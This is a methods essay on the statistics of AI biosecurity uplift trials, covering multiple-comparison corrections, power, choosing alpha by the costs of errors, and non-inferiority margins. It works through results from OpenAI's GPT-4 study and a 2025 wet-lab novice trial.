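The exact one-sided p-values are 0.057 for diagnosis, 0.057 for repair and 0.10 for reassembly, so no single part is significant even without correction. But all four totals in the AI arm are higher than all four in the other arm, which happens in one of the 70 possible assignments, so the combined p-value is 0.014.

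According to *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints*, O'Brien's tests do well when the effects on all outcomes have the same direction and a similar size. If a model helps greatly with diagnosis but not with the other parts, adding the ranks hides much of the gain. If it improves diagnosis but makes repairs worse, the effects may cancel out. A significant total also doesn't show which part improved. The FDA warns that an effect on a combined outcome may come mainly from its least important component, so organizers should report each part as well.

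### "Any" and "all"

Whether a set of tests needs correction depends on how the organizers combine the results. If uplift on any one of several outcomes is enough to support the trial's claim, each added outcome raises the probability of a false positive, so the organizers need a correction. No correction is needed if the claim requires uplift on every outcome. Such a claim is false if even one outcome has no real effect, and that outcome passes its test with a probability of at most alpha, so the probability of wrongly making the claim is also at most alpha.

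Requiring statistical significance on every outcome reduces power. The FDA calculates that two independent tests with 80% power each have only a 64% chance of both succeeding. It rejects raising alpha to 0.06 or 0.07 for each test to compensate, because this would weaken the evidence on outcomes that are all essential.

Some rules combine "any" and "all" conditions. Amazon's threshold study, for example, required at least one measure to improve in both of two comparisons. For such a rule, the analyst can take the larger of the two p-values for each measure, which needs no correction, and then correct for the number of measures. With six measures, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Dividing by all 12 tests would give 0.0042, which is stricter than necessary.

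Requiring both comparisons doesn't remove the need to correct for the number of measures. If the extra hours alone improved every revised plan in Amazon's study, only the comparison of plans written from scratch would prevent false positives. With six independent measures and no correction, at least one would pass that comparison by chance in up to 26% of trials.

Multiple comparisons also arise when a study tests several domains. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study with nearly 800 participants that found a meaningful gain in the radiological domain but not in the chemical, biological or nuclear ones. If the false-positive rate were 5% in each domain and the domains were independent, the probability of finding uplift in at least one by chance would be 19%. The paragraph on the study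 names no measures, tests or correction, so readers cannot tell what the actual false-positive rate was. Amazon's threshold study also found uplift only in the radiological domain. If the two studies had different participants, chance is a much less plausible explanation for both findings than for either alone.

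## What correction costs in power, and which error matters more

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the main result's statistical significance depended on how many other comparisons the analysts corrected for. The trial's findings are out of date because it tested GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, but the argument about its statistics still applies to any uplift trial that measures several things.

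### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people it called students, who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly gave half of each cohort GPT-4 and the internet and the other half only the internet, making four groups of 25. Everyone did the same five tasks in a random order, in a session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which answers came from participants with GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

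| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts' larger gains may not have come from their expertise. OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refused some requests. OpenAI found no significant difference on the other three metrics.

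The analysts ran a one-sided t-test for every metric, task and cohort, then repeated the analysis with the rank-sum test. After a Bonferroni correction, nothing was significant. They also used Barnard's test to compare how many people in each arm scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task, and again found no significant difference. But OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

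OpenAI does not state the corrected threshold. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts suggest 50 tests, which would make the threshold 0.001 for an overall alpha of 0.05. If so, the p-value for total accuracy was between 0.001 and 0.05. A value near 0.001 would be strong evidence of uplift, while one near 0.05 would be borderline.

The footnote also does not name the cohort. It is unlikely to be the students alone, because with 25 people per arm, a gain of 0.25 points is significant at 0.05 only if the standard deviation of people's average scores is below about 0.5 points. If it is the experts, their gain was between about 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations.

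### What 50 tests cost

For two arms of n people each, the power of a one-sided test is approximately

power = Φ(d√(n/2) − z)

where d is the true effect in standard deviations, z is the cut-off for the chosen alpha, and Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. With 25 people per arm and an effect of 0.70, the first term is 2.47. The cut-off is 1.64 at an alpha of 0.05 and 3.09 at 0.001, so the power falls from 80% to 27%.

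| Tests in the correction | Threshold for each | Power for an effect of 0.70 | Effect needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.70 |
| 5 (one metric, one cohort) | 0.01 | 56% | 0.90 |
| 10 (one metric, both cohorts) | 0.005 | 46% | 0.97 |
| 25 (all metrics, one cohort) | 0.002 | 34% | 1.05 |
| 50 (everything) | 0.001 | 27% | 1.11 |

Most of the power is lost with the first few added tests. Going from one test to five lowers power by 24 percentage points, while going from 25 to 50 lowers it by only seven. Shortening a long list of outcomes therefore recovers little power unless the organizers cut it to very few.

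Restoring 80% power at a threshold of 0.001 would take about 63 people per arm, two and a half times as many. OpenAI acknowledges that it could detect only very large effects with its sample. It limited the number of participants to save money and time and to keep hazardous knowledge from spreading.

Testing each task separately also reduces power, even before any correction. If the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks is 0.3, averaging five tasks reduces the standard deviation by about a third, so a gain of 0.70 standard deviations on the average is a gain of only 0.46 on each task. A single test of the average at 0.05 would detect this gain 80% of the time, while a test of one task at 0.001 would detect it 7% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five single-task tests would detect it is no more than 37%.

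The scoring probably made any effect even harder to detect. Walsh (2024) notes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, and could score nearly as low as someone who had found nothing. Scores like these vary widely between people of similar ability, which makes the effect smaller in standard deviations.

### Marcus's objection

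Marcus argues that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. In his view, Bonferroni's method is for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever looks interesting. He thinks OpenAI's trial had an obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. He calls the correction the opposite of p-hacking because it made a result that should count as significant look insignificant, though he assumes this was inadvertent.

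An outcome named in advance needs no correction. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) shows this with a cancer drug trial that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, for a general measure of patients' functioning, was 0.007, which Bonferroni's method raises to 0.07. If the researchers had declared that measure their main interest beforehand, the 0.007 would have needed no correction. They would not have needed a good reason for choosing it, as long as they chose it before seeing the data.

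OpenAI, however, presented five metrics side by side and did not name total accuracy as the primary outcome. Marcus picked it after the results were out. He might well have picked it beforehand, but completeness would also have been a natural choice, for either cohort. Anyone who would have counted a gain in accuracy or completeness, among experts or students, as evidence of uplift was making four comparisons. Correcting for four lowers the threshold for each to 0.0125 and the power to detect an effect of 0.70 to 59%. This seems fairer than correcting for 50 tests or not correcting at all. The footnote omits the p-value needed to tell whether total accuracy would be significant at that threshold.

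Walsh writes that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". This goes further than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy. OpenAI does not say how many of the individual comparisons would have been significant at 0.05.

Marcus also notes that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed on the formulation task, where 4 of 25 scored at least 8, against 1 of 25 without it. This is weak evidence of uplift. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, and if a single success had gone to the other arm, the ratio would have fallen from 4 to 1.5. With one success in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed six for significance at 0.05, or eleven at 0.001. Marcus also chose this task from five. If the tasks were independent and the model had no effect, at least one would have a p-value of 0.17 or less in up to 62% of trials.

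Whether to correct also depends on the claim that the test supports. According to *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), a researcher needs no correction if each test supports only a claim about its own hypothesis. OpenAI describes its trial as a "tripwire" that should warn of a dangerous model. If any of the 50 comparisons could have set off the tripwire, OpenAI was right to correct for all 50, but it should not have applied that correction to the narrower claim that GPT-4 made experts more accurate.

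OpenAI also decided which comparisons to include. It counted participants' own ratings of difficulty, which made every other threshold stricter, even though those ratings would hardly have persuaded anyone that GPT-4 was dangerous. Leaving out innovation, time and difficulty would reduce the number of tests to 20 and set the threshold at 0.0025. Publishing the experts' and students' results as two separate papers could have halved the number of tests in each, a loophole that Pawitan and Sjölander describe. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) lists this freedom to choose comparisons among the reasons the false-positive rate in many biology experiments differs from the nominal 5%.

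Even a single test can need correction if the researchers had planned a possible second one. In another of Pawitan and Sjölander's examples, a study of 100 people gives a z of 2.1, or a two-sided p-value of 0.036, but the scientist had intended to collect another 100 observations if the result was not significant. With two chances to reach significance, the cut-off must be 2.18 to keep the overall alpha at 0.05, so the first result is not significant, even though the second stage never happened. The same issue arises in an uplift trial if the organizers might extend recruitment after a disappointing result.

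Marcus recommends a larger trial of experts with one preregistered test and no Bonferroni correction. This design would satisfy both sides, because nobody could accuse the analysts of choosing the outcome to fit the data.

### Should researchers correct at all?

Epidemiologists had debated a more general version of this issue for decades. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, points out that the chance of rejecting a particular true null hypothesis is 5% whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. More tests produce more false positives in total, but they do not make any given result less reliable. Rothman compares correction to an insurance policy against false positives, but it also produces more false negatives.

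Rothman also objects to the "universal null hypothesis" he sees behind routine correction, which assumes that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. He argues that empirical research presupposes that nature follows regular laws. In his view, scientists should be willing to follow leads that may be wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings.

Frane, a critic of this position, replies that Bonferroni's method doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis, because it limits the family-wise error rate even if some effects are real. Frane also rejects a popular comparison between correction and a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and is told only that some are abnormal, not which ones, because that describes a single test of all the hypotheses together, whereas Bonferroni's method tests each one separately.

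Frane is right about the mathematics, but this does not answer Rothman's objection that correction reduces power. If a model improves every outcome in a trial, no false positive is possible, and a correction can only hide real effects. The more likely uplift is, the harder it is to justify a correction. A methods note from Evidence for Action, a health-equity research programme, similarly argues that when researchers already expect a difference between population groups, starting with a joint test only makes the difference harder to find.

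In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) say that Bonferroni's method makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely beforehand and false positives are so much worse than false negatives that a power of a few percent is acceptable. Both conditions must hold for everyone with a stake in the result. Genetics comes close to meeting them. Pawitan and Sjölander recount that researchers spent about two decades pursuing links between single genes and diseases, few of which other studies could replicate. The field then accepted a significance threshold of 0.00000005 for studies that test millions of genetic variants, knowing that it would miss real links.

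An uplift trial, by contrast, measures a handful of related outcomes. Uplift on any of them is plausible, and a false negative may mean releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

Greenland and Hofman do not conclude that researchers should never correct. They call "no adjustment" a poor extreme, especially in exploratory work with many weak possibilities. They prefer hierarchical models, which treat related effects as members of one group and pull extreme estimates towards the group's average. In a trial of five tasks with an average gain of 0.9 points, one task might show a gain of 1.8 with a standard error of 0.6. If the true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the errors are independent, the model gives this task's own result a weight of

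0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2

The revised estimate is 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.08 points. This reduces the most striking result without treating the task as uninformative. The weak point is the 0.3, which the analyst must estimate from only five tasks or justify from earlier studies.

Another option is to use fewer hypothesis tests. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, agree with their opponent Thompson that researchers should use hypothesis tests only infrequently, but disagree about whether p-values need adjusting when researchers do use them. A trial with a single primary outcome largely follows this advice, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs a rule for turning estimates into a decision.

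### Two views of alpha

OpenAI doubted that its tests suited the purpose, noting that many statistical methods aim to minimize false positives, whereas in evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". It nevertheless applied the most conservative of the common corrections. A significant result could have had practical consequences. Later in 2024, as *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* recounts, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts with planning, and raised the model's risk rating.

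*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes almost the opposite view, with its alpha of 0.005 for novel claims. Besides the risk of bad precedents, it argues that analysts have many choices that can produce a false positive and that deployment decisions may depend on the results. It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations unless earlier studies justify another figure. For 80% power in a one-sided test at 0.005, an effect of 0.4 requires 146 people per arm and an effect of 0.3 requires 260. Most of the trials that Paskov and colleagues surveyed were much smaller. With 25 people per arm, the power would be 12% for an effect of 0.4 and 6% for an effect of 0.3.

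A strict alpha also inflates the effect estimates that reach significance. With 25 people per arm, a result is significant at 0.005 only if the observed effect is at least 0.73 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant trial therefore gives an estimate at least 46% too high, and these estimates average 0.89. At an alpha of 0.05, the significant estimates average 0.70.

The proposal is less rigid than its threshold suggests. Under it, researchers report exact p-values and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. They can use less stringent thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They should also choose a single primary outcome or fix a composite in advance. If OpenAI had followed this advice and named experts' total accuracy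 as the primary outcome, the threshold would have been 0.005, five times the one it probably used. The proposal states that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research, and that experts should review it before anyone uses it for governance decisions.

In AI trials of productivity or education, a false positive means claiming a benefit that doesn't exist, and high standards of proof protect the public from exaggerated claims. In a misuse trial, the same standards favor releasing the model, because they make a real increase in danger easier to miss. An alpha of 0.005 can be sensible for a paper announcing that a model gives people dangerous abilities, but far too strict for deciding whether to add safeguards or test further.

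### Choosing alpha by its consequences

If the organizers can put rough numbers on the two errors, they can calculate which alpha does least harm. In this example, a trial has 25 people per arm, and the model either raises scores by 0.5 standard deviations or has no effect. Before the trial, both are equally likely. The developer adds safeguards if the result is significant and otherwise releases the model as it is. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 3. With p for the chance of uplift, F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss, the expected loss is

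(1 − p) × alpha × F + p × (1 − power) × M

| Alpha | Power | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 1.36 |
| 0.005 | 21% | 1.19 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 82% | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 94% | 0.30 |

The loss is lowest with an alpha near 0.40, which no journal would accept. A developer who skipped the trial and always added the safeguards would have an expected loss of 0.50, since half the time they would be responding to a false alarm. Running the trial and testing at 0.05 is therefore worse than always adding the safeguards, because the trial would falsely reassure the developer about so many dangerous models.

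The best alpha depends heavily on the assumptions. The cut-off that minimizes the loss is

z = δ/2 + ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)] / δ

where δ is d√(n/2), here 1.77, and ln is the natural logarithm. With even odds and a miss three times as costly, z is 0.88 − 0.62, or 0.26, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.40. The next table keeps the size of the trial and the possible effect the same.

| Chance of uplift before the trial | Cost of a miss (a false alarm costs 1) | Best alpha |
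|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.002 |

If uplift is as likely as not, an alpha of 0.005 is best only if a false alarm is about 20 times as bad as a miss, and 0.001 only if it is about 49 times as bad. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, 0.005 is best when the chance of uplift is a little under 2%. Someone who thinks a model is almost certainly harmless can therefore defend a strict alpha even if a miss would be worse than a false alarm. But a developer who runs a trial because earlier tests raised concerns can hardly assume the chance of uplift is that low.

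The example also leaves out that real models can have any size of effect and that a developer can choose between many levels of safeguards. False alarms may do more harm than they first appear to, because safeguards can block legitimate research and repeated false warnings teach people to ignore the next one. The harm from a rare catastrophe is extremely hard to estimate, so a ratio of 3 or 30 may be little more than a guess. Still, choosing 0.05 or 0.005 by convention also implies some combination of odds and harms, even though the organizers haven't written it down.

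A loose alpha is also a poor basis for a public claim. If the trial in the example is significant at 0.40, the probability that the model gives uplift rises only from 50% to 70%, compared with 98% if it is significant at 0.005. One solution is to fix two thresholds in advance, a loose one for taking precautions and a strict one for announcing that uplift exists. A p-value of 0.03 on total accuracy would then have led to more testing or safeguards without anyone claiming that the trial had proved GPT-4 dangerous.

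Recruiting more people helps more than adjusting alpha. With 100 people per arm, the best alpha in the original example falls to 0.07, and the expected loss at that alpha falls to 0.06. Even with alpha set at 0.005, the larger trial has an expected loss of 0.26, slightly lower than the smaller trial's loss at its best alpha.

Pawitan and Sjölander ask who decides which error matters more. A developer loses money and time from a false alarm, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss. The developer therefore has reason to prefer a strict alpha, which also looks like scientific caution. A government institute could specify the odds and losses instead, or a reviewer could apply different ones afterwards, as long as the developer publishes the exact p-value.

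## What a non-significant result shows

A p-value above alpha can mean that the model gave no uplift, or that the trial could not detect the uplift it gave. RAND's red-team study, with only 12 teams, left both possibilities open, and a much larger trial can too.

### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The AI arm could use that summer's leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Assessors did not know which arm the results came from. The preregistered primary outcome was success on all three tasks of a "core sequence" (cell culture, molecular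 cloning and virus production).

| Outcome | AI arm (77 people) | Internet-only arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
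| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

For the core sequence, the p-value of 0.759 means that if AI access affected nobody, about 76% of random assignments would put at least four of the nine successful people in the AI arm.

Cell culture came closest to significance, but the result depends on which participants are included. The main analysis includes everyone, while a "per-protocol" analysis includes only people who met the attendance requirement, normally at least 35 sessions. In the per-protocol analysis, 51 of 64 people in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 in the other arm (p = 0.025). Excluding people after random assignment can bias the comparison, because AI access may influence who stays. The exclusions here look fairly harmless, since they removed 13 people from one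 arm and 12 from the other, and two of those removed from each arm had succeeded. Still, random assignment protects only the full analysis from this bias.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.0125, which even the per-protocol result would not meet. They nevertheless write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". An exploratory analysis partly supports this claim, because the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). The evidence suggests that AI access helps with this task but does not establish that it does.

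The team first registered a z-test, then switched to Fisher's test because so few people had succeeded. They made the switch before learning who was in which arm. The z-test would have given a nominally significant p-value of about 0.04 for cell culture in the full analysis, but the result was not significant under Fisher's test. This is some reassurance that nobody chose the test to fit the data.

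### How the power disappeared

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people per arm, a one-sided z-test at 0.05 would have detected that difference 90% of the time. Without AI, their assumed rate for cell culture was close to the actual rate (53% assumed, 55% actual), but their assumed rates were too high for molecular cloning (58.5% assumed, 18% actual) and virus production (42% assumed, 12% actual).

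Requiring success on all three tasks lowered the already low rates. If success on each task had been independent of the others, about 1% of the internet-only arm would have completed the sequence. In fact, 6.6% did, partly because the same capable people tended to succeed on more than one task.

Nine successes among 153 people provide very little information. If AI access had no effect, each success was about equally likely to fall in either arm, so the comparison is much like tossing nine coins, and the 144 failures add almost nothing. A significant result required at least eight of the nine successes to be in the AI arm. If AI access doubled the success rate, each success would have a two-thirds chance of being in the AI arm, and the chance of at least eight being there would be 14%. If AI access tripled the rate, that chance would still be only 30%. The planned success rates would have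 produced about 45 successes, and 28 of those in the AI arm would have been enough for significance.

A real doubling would also have produced more successes, so the trial's overall power was somewhat higher than 14%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate seen in the internet-only arm, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect one of 3. They do not name the test behind these figures, which look too high for Fisher's test, the one they used. An exact calculation for that test gives about 24% and 59%. Both sets of figures depend on the internet-only success rate, which was estimated from five successes and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

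This kind of calculation is legitimate after a trial because it uses effect sizes chosen independently of the result. Calculating power for the observed effect would be pointless, because that figure depends almost entirely on the p-value and is always low when the result is not significant.

A trial would need about 250 people per arm to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power. Making the task easier or measuring partial progress would require far fewer people.

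### What the interval excludes

The interval for the effect is more informative than the p-value, but its meaning depends on the scale. For the core sequence, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This excludes both the 21.6-point gain that the team had planned for and the 15-point gain that forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The forecasts come from a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

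Measured as a risk ratio, the forecast effect is still consistent with the trial. The forecasts imply that AI access multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial gives good evidence that AI did not help an extra 15 in 100 of these novices succeed, but it cannot exclude a doubling of their success rate. These findings are compatible because doubling a low success rate adds few successes.

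According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That is reasonable given how hard the tasks were for novices, with or without AI. It is less reasonable for someone who estimates risk by multiplying a small number of capable attackers by the model's relative effect, because the trial leaves that effect very uncertain.

The same caution applies to smaller findings. Hong and colleagues write that people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and that this counts against a simple dose-response relationship. But the estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The estimate suggests that heavier users did better, and the interval is wide enough that they may have done much better.

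Comparing two p-values can mislead in a similar way. The odds ratios linking reasoning test scores to success at cell culture were almost the same in the two arms, at 1.95 in the internet-only arm and 1.84 in the AI arm. But the association was significant only in the internet-only arm (p = 0.020, compared with p = 0.075 in the AI arm), which could be misread as evidence that AI made reasoning ability matter less. Hong and colleagues rightly tested the difference between the odds ratios directly, found a p-value of 0.90, and did not claim a difference.

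### Pooling the five tasks

Because the primary outcome was so uninformative, the team also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. This kind of analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect size is before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, so, unlike a confidence interval, you can read it directly as the range where the effect probably lies, if the prior and the model are reasonable.

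The model has roughly this form:

log odds(success on task j) = aⱼ + bⱼ × (1 for the AI arm, 0 for the internet-only arm) + person effect

The model gives each task its own difficulty, aⱼ, and its own AI effect, bⱼ. It pulls the five AI effects towards their average, strongly if they seem to vary little and hardly at all if they seem to vary a lot. This is called partial pooling, and the hierarchical models that Greenland and Hofman prefer to correcting for multiple comparisons do it too.

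For the core sequence, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI access helped. The direct estimate was 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because the AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the core sequence had too few successes (4 against 5) to outweigh that. For a "typical" task that nobody in the trial attempted, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI access would help.

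Readers can easily mistake these model-based figures for the direct result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives completion rates of 5% and 7%, followed by a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift. That range comes from the pooled model, and the direct interval is much wider.

The prior can narrow an interval considerably when successes are rare. If an analyst used only the core sequence, with a normal prior for the logarithm of the risk ratio centred on no effect, a prior standard deviation of 1 would change the interval from 0.24–2.62 to about 0.30–2.35. A standard deviation of 0.5 would change it to about 0.43–1.95, with an upper limit a quarter lower than the original and no additional participants. Hong and colleagues call their priors "weakly informative" but do not report them in the paper, although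 their code is public. The prior for how much the AI effect varies between tasks is especially important, because five tasks provide little information about that variation and a prediction for a new task depends on it.

The analysts also state that they decided to pool after seeing the results. They compared four models by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Including person effects improved the score from about −363 to −309, but pooling the AI effects across tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0, so the data provide very little evidence for pooling over five separate effects. Pooling is sensible for related laboratory skills, but it is still largely an assumption.

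### Does the trial rule out a 2.6-fold effect?

Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift per task is probably modest, with an upper bound "excluding effects over 2.6X". This fairly describes the statistical model's estimate for an average task, but it would be wrong to treat it as a general limit on what the AI models could do.

The limits for individual tasks are higher, at 3.3 for virus production and 4.4 for RNA quantification. An average across tasks also mixes very different base rates. An odds ratio of 2 nearly doubles a success rate of 6.6%, to 12.3%, but raises a rate of 78% only to 87%, which is a risk ratio of 1.13. A "typical" risk ratio therefore depends on how hard the typical task is. (The direct interval for the core sequence also happens to end at 2.62, but that is a coincidence.)

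The limit applies only to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of worst-case risk. METR suggests running trials like this about twice a year, which would at least keep such limits from going badly out of date.

### Progress short of success

With a yes-or-no outcome, someone who failed at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. The team therefore divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. They fitted a proportional-odds model to each task and estimated probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI access helped people get further. With a weak prior, these correspond roughly to one-sided p-values from 0.19 to 0.04. This is the best evidence of uplift in the trial, although the analysis was exploratory.

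The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps (16 of 17 by Active Site's count), all but the final step of molecular cloning. As with Marcus's coin argument, the count overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent. Participants must pass the earlier steps to reach a later one, so an early lead tends to persist. More people in the AI arm started the tasks, which may reflect confidence as much as skill.

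The count also depends on the choice of steps. For virus production, the list uses a looser intermediate standard than the milestone the team registered. Ten people in each arm reached the registered milestone, so the success rate was slightly lower in the AI arm, which had slightly more people. Future trials could avoid this problem by registering the full list of steps and naming the ordinal score as the primary outcome.

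### Testing for "no important uplift"

To support a claim that a model gives no important uplift, the organizers have to choose a margin before seeing the data. This is the smallest uplift they would consider important, such as 10 percentage points. The null hypothesis is then that uplift is at least as large as the margin, so a significant result is evidence that uplift is below it. A small, noisy trial can no longer support the claim just by failing to detect uplift.

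Drug researchers use this approach in non-inferiority trials, to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. In an uplift trial, the organizers want to show that the AI arm is not better than the control arm by more than the margin. They can do so at an alpha of 0.05 if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the difference is below the margin. An equivalence test also requires the lower bound to be above minus the margin, but this is rarely relevant to misuse, because a model that hinders attackers is not a danger.

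For the wet-lab trial's core sequence, the one-sided upper bound on uplift is about 5.4 points. The trial would have supported a claim of no important uplift if the team had set a margin of 10 points in advance, but not if they had set one of 5 points. Hong and colleagues set no margin because they designed the trial to detect uplift. Choosing a margin of 6 points now would not support the claim, because the choice would be made with the result already known.

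It may seem odd that a trial with so little power to detect a doubling could exclude a gain of 10 points. The reason is that success rates near zero vary little from sample to sample, so their difference is fairly precise even though their ratio is not. If the model truly has no effect and a proportion p of each arm succeeds, the number of people needed per arm is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / M²

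where M is the margin, 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided alpha of 0.05, and 0.842 gives 80% power.

| Success rate in both arms | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 304 per arm | 76 per arm | 19 per arm |
| 20% | 791 | 198 | 49 |
| 50% | 1,237 | 309 | 77 |

The smallest numbers are only a rough guide, because they rely on a normal approximation. The method is also easy to abuse. An organizer who wants a reassuring result can set a task so hard that nobody completes it in eight weeks, with or without AI, and then exclude a 10-point gain with a small trial. The margin has to suit the task, because when almost nobody succeeds unaided, even a rise from 1% to 6% could be alarming.

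Secret AI use in the internet-only arm, poorly trained participants and dropout are also more dangerous in a margin test. They usually make a false claim of uplift less likely in an ordinary test, but they make false reassurance more likely in a margin test because they shrink the measured difference. The per-protocol analysis is therefore often more cautious. For cell culture, its 95% interval extends to a gain of 31.8 points, compared with 28.1 in the full analysis, so neither analysis comes close to showing that AI gave no important help with that task.

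Four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Inexperience with AI is harder to correct for, because an upper bound on uplift accounts for chance in the random assignment but not for participants who use the model poorly.

### When nobody succeeds

Small red-team trials often end with no successes at all in the AI arm. If each person independently has a chance p of success, the probability that n people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

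p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When no attempts succeed, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate for samples of about 30 or more. Zero successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could be as high as one in four. At that rate, another ten attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

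In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, all 12 protocols written with the model had at least two critical failures. By the same calculation, up to 22% of similar experts might write a protocol with fewer than two when using the model. This is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, which was about the average, but one expert who succeeds may matter more than the average of 12.

These bounds apply to the success rate with AI, not to uplift. If nobody succeeds in the internet-only arm either, its success rate has the same upper bound, and the trial gives no information about the ratio of the two rates.

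### The case against testing

The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had five people per arm and illustrates how little a test can detect at that size. There are three ways to count its successes.

| Definition of success | AI arm | Internet-only arm | One-sided Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.26 |
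| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.50 |

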